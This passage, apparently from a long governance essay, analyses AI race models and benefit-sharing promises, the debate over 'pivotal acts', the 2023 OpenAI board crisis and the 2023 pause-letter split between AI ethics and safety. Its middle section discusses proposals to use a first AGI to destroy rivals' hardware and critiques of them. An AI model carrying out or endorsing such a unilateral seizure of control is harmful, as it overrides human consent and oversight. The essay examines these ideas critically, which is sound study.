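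In the race model, that example suggests that the effect on safety could be very small. If everyone in the world got an equal share of the $488 billion, a country of 1.4 billion people would receive a little over $80 billion at today's world population, while the winner kept $4.5 trillion. To a government that cared only about the money, losing would be worth about 2% as much as winning. Enmity would then be 0.98, and a leader ahead by 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.204. Even if the winner gave away half of its winnings, the leader's safety would rise only to 0.24.

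This calculation is crude. A poor country may value its first $80 billion far more than the winner values its last $80 billion. A government may also care less about money than about whether the winner will dominate it, in which case it would want limits on the winner's power. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares out the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of it in private hands.

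### What kind of promise would work

A promise to share the prize with the rival does much more. Suppose the teams can divide the prize like money, and the leader is again ahead by 0.2. If only the leader promises to share, it has to offer the follower 80% of the prize before it can choose full safety. The leader's expected share stays the same, because it exchanges a 20% chance of the whole prize for a guaranteed 20%.

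The leader does much better if both teams make the promise. If they agree that whoever wins will give 44% of the prize to the loser, enmity falls to 0.2, which is low enough for full safety, and the leader can expect 56% of the prize instead of 20%. So a leader that cares only about itself has good reason to want a fairly even split, provided the follower accepts the same terms.

The follower also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will hand over the 80%, it values losing at 0.4, so enmity is 0.6 and the leader's safety falls from 1 to a third. The follower would have good reason to doubt the promise because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, a firm rich enough to owe a windfall would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and might find loopholes or bribe and threaten judges. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists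 benefit sharing among the ways to build trust between racing nations, but only as a soft commitment, because hard ones are probably not technically feasible.

Rivals can partly solve this problem by paying some of what they promise in advance, as the stranded driver in Parfit's story could have done by leaving a gold watch as a deposit. The Windfall Clause has firms pay small amounts before they reach windfall profits, partly to show that they intend to keep their commitment. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving the bodies that distribute the money a stake in the firm. They worry more about competition, because investors may prefer firms that haven't signed, which would make a public-spirited firm less likely to win. They think paying in shares instead of cash might solve this, but accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid perverse incentives.

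Governments could attach benefits to a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade countries behind the frontier to sign. It cites a 2025 report by Claire Dennis and others, who think leading countries might join to gain a larger share of the world market. The paper also describes a proposal to certify countries that meet safety standards, under which members would restrict AI trade with non-members. A country that broke the rules would then lose AI trade immediately, and that threat is more credible than a promise of profits decades away.

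What the leader shares matters a lot. Sharing the means to build advanced AI can add new racers and shrink the lead. If the leader's help cuts its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 while halving enmity from 1 to 0.5, its safety stays at 0.2 and nobody is better off. Sharing money or the use of finished AI products could make losing more bearable while helping the follower catch up less.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes instead that under complete openness, where every lab immediately publishes every capability finding, all the labs slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In the 2013 model, a lead of zero is the most dangerous position because either team can still pull ahead by cutting precautions. In Gan's model, no lab can pull ahead because each lab's progress immediately becomes everyone's. Gan warns that real labs publish late and keep some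 work private, which brings back part of the race, and that foreign rivals can also read the findings.

### Newer models of the race

Gan's model also gives a rough idea of how much a fairer division might reduce the risk. In the starting case, three labs compete for a prize that makes up half of the industry's total value, each keeps an equal share of the rest whoever wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize makes up only a quarter of the total, the labs cut the share of computing power they use to advance capabilities from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. A limit on research that binds all three labs would bring the chance down to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest for the prize accounts for less of the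 danger.

Recent work mostly supports the 2013 paper's finding that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if someone succeeds.

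There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices came partly from fear of falling behind and from what their opponents did, not just from a willingness to take risks. This fits the idea that the pain of losing drives carelessness, though the volunteers had far less to lose than a government does.

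All of this assumes that teams know how dangerous their shortcuts are. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the leader could maintain full safety. That changes if both teams think the danger is half what it really is. The follower can overtake with a safety level just under 0.8. The true risk of disaster is then about 20%, but the follower believes it is 10%, so it values overtaking at 0.9 and holding back at 0.8. It overtakes, the leader responds, and both keep cutting safety until the follower has no precautions left and the leader's safety level is 0.2. Enmity would have to fall to 0.1 to make full safety possible again.

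So people who warn about extinction are right that it matters whether developers understand the danger. But in the original example with an enmity of 1, both teams understand it perfectly and the leader still ends up at 0.2.

Teams can also misjudge how much they would lose by coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that a country makes its opponents more likely to race by racing itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

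In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. In its model, two countries each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments think catastrophe would be bad enough, each does best by pausing. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less they need to fear catastrophe for a stable pause to be possible. At intermediate levels of fear, both governments would sometimes rather pause together than race, but neither dares to go first, so the outcome depends on trust. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely, but the result about the winner's advantage agrees with the 2013 model.

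The 2013 finding that ignorance is safest has held up less well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other, instead of choosing it once. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, they restrain themselves out of self-interest, and in a middle range either can happen. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, ignorance was safest because a team that saw a close rival could only respond by cutting precautions. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also slow down when they see their rival slow down.

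## Acting without consent: pivotal acts and OpenAI's 2023 board

Some people in AI safety have hoped that the first developer to build a safe AGI would end the race with a pivotal act. Critch argued against this plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He wrote that dozens of people had argued for it to him, at least a dozen of them seriously.

As he reconstructs it, the case has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it with extreme care.
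2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware, perhaps with drones that carry small electromagnetic weapons.

Critch accepts the first two steps but not the third, because the group that builds AGI doesn't have to do the stopping itself. Well before AGI, it will probably build other things that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders can then help regulate AI.

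One of his readers doubted the second step too, and asked why a safe AGI couldn't protect people while other projects continued, for instance by supplying vaccines or deterring attacks. The answer depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend, and the reader conceded that attackers often have the advantage.

### Harm from the intention alone

Critch's main objection applies long before anyone builds AGI. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and Critch expects these people to be bad at working with other organisations. As the company grows, they will also start to distrust new colleagues who seem too friendly with outsiders. If they ever get hold of a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

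The rivals will find out, because staff change jobs. They then have more reason to hurry, since the winner will take everything and an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. In the race model, they would have high enmity. Critch adds in a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), that the company's own chief executive should be nervous, because a developer willing to sabotage other firms for the greater good might also sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the boss.

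All of this is prediction, since Critch has no example of a company that pursued a pivotal act. He notes with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to support the idea. Their apparent lack of support fits his view that such plans are bad for an institution, but a company that had one would also have good reason to keep quiet.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as a runaway AI, but that AI companies are the wrong people to plan it. The original version of his post referred to "legitimate" regulation, and a commenter complained that the word blurs several claims together. Calling a Covid test illegitimate, for example, could mean that it doesn't work, or that it works but lacks official approval. Critch agreed and referred instead to "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is narrower and more useful, because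 readers can check whether governments and companies have agreed to something.

### Many acts by many institutions

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI weak enough to be harmless couldn't carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody will have to align a very powerful AI, while Critch concludes that nobody should attempt a pivotal act alone.

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each do part of the work. He imagines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but one company could instead design the emitters and several states could install them on their own territory. Critch thinks this would be safer, because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier,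 because nobody would seem about to transform it single-handedly, though he doesn't predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening these plans are. He added that Critch's plan might sound less frightening only because it was vague, and that nobody could tell until Critch filled in the details.

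Yudkowsky is right that Critch had not shown that any such process would work. A commenter who designs hardware and software systems pointed out that the network might be in the United States while the suspected AI was in China or Russia, which could be awkward if those countries hadn't already agreed to the plan. Spreading the work among many institutions may reduce the number that hold out, but it doesn't remove the need for force against those that do.

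Another commenter argued against ruling out pivotal acts. This commenter would gladly choose a process if it were the most likely way to succeed, but feared that extra steps and participants would slow down the most careful developers, who would already be behind the careless ones. The commenter also distinguished between being unlikely to cause a disaster and being unlikely to suffer one. When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm the tests might have done, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a company that rules out a pivotal act may make itself less dangerous but leave the world in more danger.

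Much of this dispute is about whether anyone can persuade governments to act. One reader told Critch that supporters of pivotal acts were just more pessimistic than he was, not committing a fallacy, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suggested treating technical and political ability as partial substitutes. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's agreement, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no technical skill. Real plans need some of each, and more of one when they have less of the other. Critch liked this framing.

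### Why the world pushes back

Critch was writing about companies that plan something drastic. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) makes a similar argument about much of what AI safety does. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who already worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo isn't accusing anyone of selfishness, but outsiders find it hard to tell people who want power for good reasons from people who simply want power, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain from it.

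He thinks the AI safety community does this more than most advocacy groups. Its members focus on results, and power is an obvious way to get them. Many also believe that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late. These beliefs also underlie doom-conditional reasoning.

Ngo argues that the world has strong defences against people who accumulate power, whatever their motives. His examples are critics who have attacked AI safety for its billionaire donors and for opposing the release of models, journalists who have treated it as a conspiracy, and a movement formed against it by people who want faster progress and open-source AI. He expects these struggles to get harder, because more people will realise that control over AI is worth having and some of them will be extremely good at winning it. These examples show that AI safety has opponents, but not how much difference they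 have made. Ngo also warns that people easily overrate bad publicity, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would.

He suggests two main remedies. One is to focus on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and making sure that nobody gains too much power from AI. The other is to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since the danger will become more obvious with time and competent people will respond to it. He later added that people should stop thinking it is their job to ensure that things go well. Someone who thinks it is their job will try to control others in case they spoil the plan, and when the others resist, more control will seem necessary.

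A reader objected that nobody would mind if someone went to networking events to find a job in housing policy. Ngo answered that they would be seeking power if they pitched themselves at every opportunity to the most powerful people they could find, but not if they went to one event. He also rejected the idea that clever people can escape the backlash by seeking power in the right way. His remedies are meant to leave AI safety with less power, and he accepts that a group putting legitimacy first will find it harder to get its own ideas adopted when others disagree.

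Another critic thought the remedies were fine in principle but expected neither to help much. This critic thought AI safety needed something closer to "our" people in power, meaning people with a rare combination of qualities, and more legitimacy for the narrow part of the field that had the right ideas. Ngo replied that an exaggerated estimate of doom had driven the critic, like Yudkowsky, to this view. He said that from the outside it looked like a cognitive bias that makes people overrate strategies for gaining power.

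The critic denied that the strategy followed from the estimate. The critic argued that both came from a model of the situation, so which strategies look best depends much more on why doom seems likely than on how likely it is. The critic also wanted any gain in power to come with limits on its later use, and found the idea of unlimited power "suspicious and icky".

The critic is right about the logic. Two people who both put the chance of doom at 90% could disagree completely about strategy if one thought the main problem was technical and the other thought it was careless governments. But for the same reason, a high estimate of doom doesn't support the claim that broad legitimacy is useless. That claim needs its own evidence about how institutions behave, and neither side in the exchange offered much.

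A later reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero for a different reason. The reviewer thinks the US electoral system will polarise AI safety once it becomes a prominent issue there, no matter how cooperative its advocates are. Advocates would then face a trade-off between getting enough attention to pass laws and keeping the issue out of party politics, and the reviewer thinks Ngo offers little help with that.

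### Five days at OpenAI

This dispute got something like a practical test in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive. Unlike burning the world's GPUs, firing a chief executive is legal, and a board can reverse it. But the directors used their formal power over one of the world's leading AI developers without first getting the agreement of the people they needed to make the decision work.

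OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge, and its independent directors held no shares. In 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was chair and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

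Sutskever testified in 2025 that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). It hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email because he worried it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

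On Friday 17 November the four directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, would take over temporarily. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company within hours.

The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't come back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner answering, in effect, that it would be consistent. Someone who cared only about safe AGI could reasonably say that about a company they believed was dangerous. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he didn't think these were extreme enough. The employees later quoted the remark to the board as a grievance.

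Sutskever, speaking from memory two years later, said the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said that he hated the idea, that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all, and that practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly.

Murati quickly tried to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter against the board. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. In the letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may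 quit unless the board leaves*, the staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

Sutskever signed it too. On 21 November, four days after the firing, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

### What defeated the board

The staff had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The day after the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell told the news site The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. By that night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman back.

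The letter may also exaggerate how strongly the staff felt. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays Business Insider's reporting that they didn't much want to work for Microsoft, which they considered bureaucratic. So the board may have given in to a threat that many signatories didn't want to carry out. A commenter on the forum post *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* describes employees who didn't fully support the letter but felt overwhelming pressure to sign, and guesses that these employees were a minority. The commenter thinks money was a huge factor, but also that it looked "pretty shady" for the board to do something drastic and then refuse to explain it.

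The board explained itself badly. It had 52 pages of accusations but gave the public one sentence, with no example. Toner said only later, in a podcast interview, that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter and that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*, she also said that people with terrible experiences of Altman were afraid to speak up in case he stayed in power.

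A fuller explanation might not have saved the decision. Sutskever testified that he got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He didn't speak to several of the people he named as witnesses, because, he said, "it didn't occur to me", and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. If the directors had published the memo, Altman could have attacked it on all these points. Checking it first would have meant talking to more people, which would have made the firing easier to defend but risked Altman hearing about it before they could act.

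The directors needed someone the staff trusted to vouch for the decision, and Murati was the obvious candidate. Toner has testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and that she never told her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant reason for it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realise that the outcome depended on her. Murati remembers her actions as an effort to hold the company together. In June 2026 she told a conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026).

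The effects of money, poor explanation and a lack of legitimacy are therefore hard to separate. The staff didn't dispute that the rules allowed the board to fire Altman, but they refused to accept that these directors were fit to decide. The share sale gave them a strong reason to refuse. A better explanation might have won some of them over, but nobody can say how many. The evidence does show that the directors misjudged how people would react. Sutskever hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. In terms of the earlier example, the board put all its effort into finding the right decision and hardly considered whether anyone would adopt it.

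This supports Ngo only in part. The people who beat the board were employees with shares and a large investor with jobs to offer, while the public, which AGI would also affect, had no say. The case is good evidence that a board needs the consent of people who can quit, but weaker evidence that broad public legitimacy makes AI safer. Ngo's critic could fairly answer that the directors lost because they had too few influential allies.

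People in AI safety still disagree about the firing. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) planned to offer bounties for answers to a set of questions, including one about the OpenAI board. In the discussion that followed, one commenter called the firing a colossal failure of legitimacy or strategy, most likely both, and said it had damaged the reputation of AI safety. Another thought it had been neutral or mildly good, because Altman was going to gain full control and sideline the safety staff anyway. This commenter mainly criticized the directors for acting too early, before anything notably strange had happened.

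### Whether safety was the motive

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. These findings contradict the account that safety advocates were trying to stop a reckless company.

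WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved quickly, without fully investigating, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had believed that removing him would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only this summary, not the report itself. The committee that oversaw the review belonged to the board that replaced the old one, and it endorsed the decision to rehire Altman.

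Much of what we know about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, which went to trial in spring 2026. Toner's testimony mostly agrees with WilmerHale's account. She said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever testified that he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

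Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she didn't believe him (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever had made a similar accusation in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he knew about it only second-hand and didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. A Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE quotes him as calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

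McCauley made the connection most clearly. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had also come to doubt that the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A board that can't find out what its company is doing can't stop it from doing something dangerous. So the directors could have been worried about long-run safety even though no unsafe product led them to act, and WilmerHale's finding doesn't rule that out.

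Altman denied the accusations, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

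If the directors wanted to make OpenAI safer, they don't seem to have succeeded. In a December 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Toner said their goal had been to strengthen the company and make it "more able to achieve its mission". Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she worried the new directors had less experience of safety than their predecessors. She also said that OpenAI broke up her team and another that worked on keeping very powerful AI under human control. Nobody has shown that the failed firing caused this, and a more cautious board might have lost the same arguments more slowly, but the two directors who left had no further chance to object.

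### Letting outsiders in

Employees still had power over OpenAI's leaders three years later. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe one confrontation. Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects them to the company's investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

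This time safety staff were the ones complaining about a sudden dismissal and unclear rules. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact in the investigation for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, so everyone was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI defended the firings by alleging a "breach of trust", the phrase in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

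The 2023 board had depended on what Altman and a few executives chose to tell it. Outside experts who can check for themselves give a board, a government or the public another source of information, if the company can't easily silence them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders more access that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can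 remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements should make it harder for a company to mislead people about its models. But AI companies let these assessors in by choice, whereas the law requires banks to admit their examiners. Ngo has more recently argued that the main lesson of the past decade is how heavily AI companies "captured" AI safety, and what it would have taken to prevent this. He thinks the field can't reliably improve the world until it gets much better at dealing with adversaries, and that it should start by talking honestly about what the companies are doing. Assessors may find it difficult to speak honestly about a company when they need its permission to return the next year.

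More access did not satisfy Anthropic's critics. On 18 November 2026, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticize its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and accelerationists, who disagree with each other about almost everything else in AI policy.

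METR's staff can help people judge whether Anthropic tells the truth about its models, which is a matter of public trust. The signatories' complaint is closer to one about legitimacy. They object to Anthropic's decision to join the race, which it made without asking them, so even a perfectly honest report on the company's next model wouldn't answer their complaint.

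## The 2023 pause letter and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

In 2023, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both wanted governments to regulate AI companies, but unlike Anthropic's critics in 2026, they did not sign a joint document.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an open letter urging all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had come out two weeks earlier. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and said governments should impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. More than 2,000 people signed in late March 2023, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Early signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner.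 The Institute's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype's Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) described the Institute as one of the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation.

The letter opened by claiming that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The works the Institute cited for this included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning.

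On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that they agreed with parts of the letter, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those parts. Their paper had warned against language that makes people imagine a mind behind the text, yet the Institute cited it in a letter about "powerful digital minds".

### What each side asked for

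The two sets of demands overlapped a good deal:

| Subject | Pause letter | Stochastic Parrots authors |
|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | Stop for at least six months, by government order if necessary | No pause, but regulation of what companies choose to build |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | People should always know when they are looking at it |
| Openness | Independent audits, certification and tracking of large computing resources | Companies must disclose their training data and model designs |
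| Liability | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders must answer for what their products produce |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not academics who depend on Silicon Valley either; the people AI affects most should have a say |

Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. That is too harsh, because the Institute had asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, and had called for watermarks and liability. But the complaint was fair about the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce and the artists whose work companies use without paying, because the Institute mentioned neither group.

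The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers "deeply concerning" and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. It wrote that present harms and future risks "are not mutually exclusive challenges".

### Why they didn't ask together

By the end of March, both sides had publicly called for watermarks, liability and some way for outsiders to see what companies were doing, but they never did so together.

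The biggest obstacle was probably the letter's reason for a pause. Anyone who signed had to accept that labs were racing to build digital minds that nobody could reliably control. Gebru and colleagues thought this language was itself harmful, because it encourages people to trust chatbots too much and shifts blame from companies to machines. The Institute could easily have added a paragraph about workers, but removing the claim about digital minds would have removed its main argument for a pause.

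The way the Institute drafted the letter didn't help. Its staff wrote the text and consulted experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first heard of the letter when someone asked them to sign it. The Institute doesn't name any of the four Stochastic Parrots authors among the people it consulted. Critics who first see a letter when they are asked to sign it can accept or refuse, but they can't negotiate the wording.

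The critics also had little trust in the Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to it. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter set out priorities that benefited the Institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and colleagues objected to a footnote in which the Institute listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. They said the harm eugenics had done was real, not potential.

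Some of the disagreements were much smaller. Mitchell complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and the Institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run was a good enough measure. The two sides could have settled this quickly if they had been on speaking terms.

### What each side holds against the other

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety began before the 2023 pause letter. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects each side's complaints about the other, but it omits some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every complaint.

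People in AI ethics complain most about attention and money. They see AI safety as better organised and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into government. In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy put into AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship that placed an adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

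These examples show that AI safety had money and access, but not that it took them from AI ethics. A funder that wants to prevent catastrophes might otherwise have spent the $336 million on pandemics. Some people in AI safety deny that there is an imbalance. Researchers have also run experiments on a separate question, whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms.

Other complaints are more personal. People who had spent their careers on algorithmic harms struggled to get funding, and some suffered professionally at companies that now spend heavily on AI safety concerns. They then heard safety people dismiss their work as "pet issues" or a fight over status, and watched some of them gloat about their own press coverage.

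Safety researchers mainly complain that their critics dismiss the danger without arguing against it. Bristow and colleagues found critics calling the concern a fetish, pseudo-religious and untethered from reality, and calling language models "spicy autocorrect". That last description is now hard to defend, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relied on a language model to grade the papers in their study of the divide. Safety researchers also resent the label TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that some critics trace to eugenics. Even if the critics are right about the history, it doesn't show that safety researchers are wrong about the danger.

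The complaint is fair about the insults but not about AI ethics as a whole, because some people in the field also make arguments. Müller and Spielkamp, for instance, argue that probabilities of AGI are only opinions collected from experts, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that people who treat AGI as inevitable forget that we could decide not to build it. Someone in AI safety can answer both arguments.

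Müller and Spielkamp also make a version of the instrumental reply. They suggest that human rights violations may erode democracy, and that weakened democracies may fail to coordinate against existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but accept that it needs empirical research.

Yet they think real dialogue is impossible while AI safety relies on expected value, because the enormous value of the future will always outweigh present harms. This is only partly right, because the more valuable survival is, the more any effect of present harms on the chance of survival matters. If rights violations do lead to failed coordination, as they argue, those violations would carry a great deal of weight in an expected value calculation.

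### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 safety and ethics terms, then had a language model discard the irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the terms in their papers. They then built a network linking co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

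Of all collaborations, 83.1% stayed within one field, compared with about half if safety and ethics specialists had picked co-authors at random. Safety researchers worked with each other in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers in 68.2%. These three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the count had only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out researchers who use both vocabularies or assigned each of them to one side. Such researchers make up about half of the network and are the most likely to connect the fields, so the 83.1% figure may make the fields look more separate than they are.

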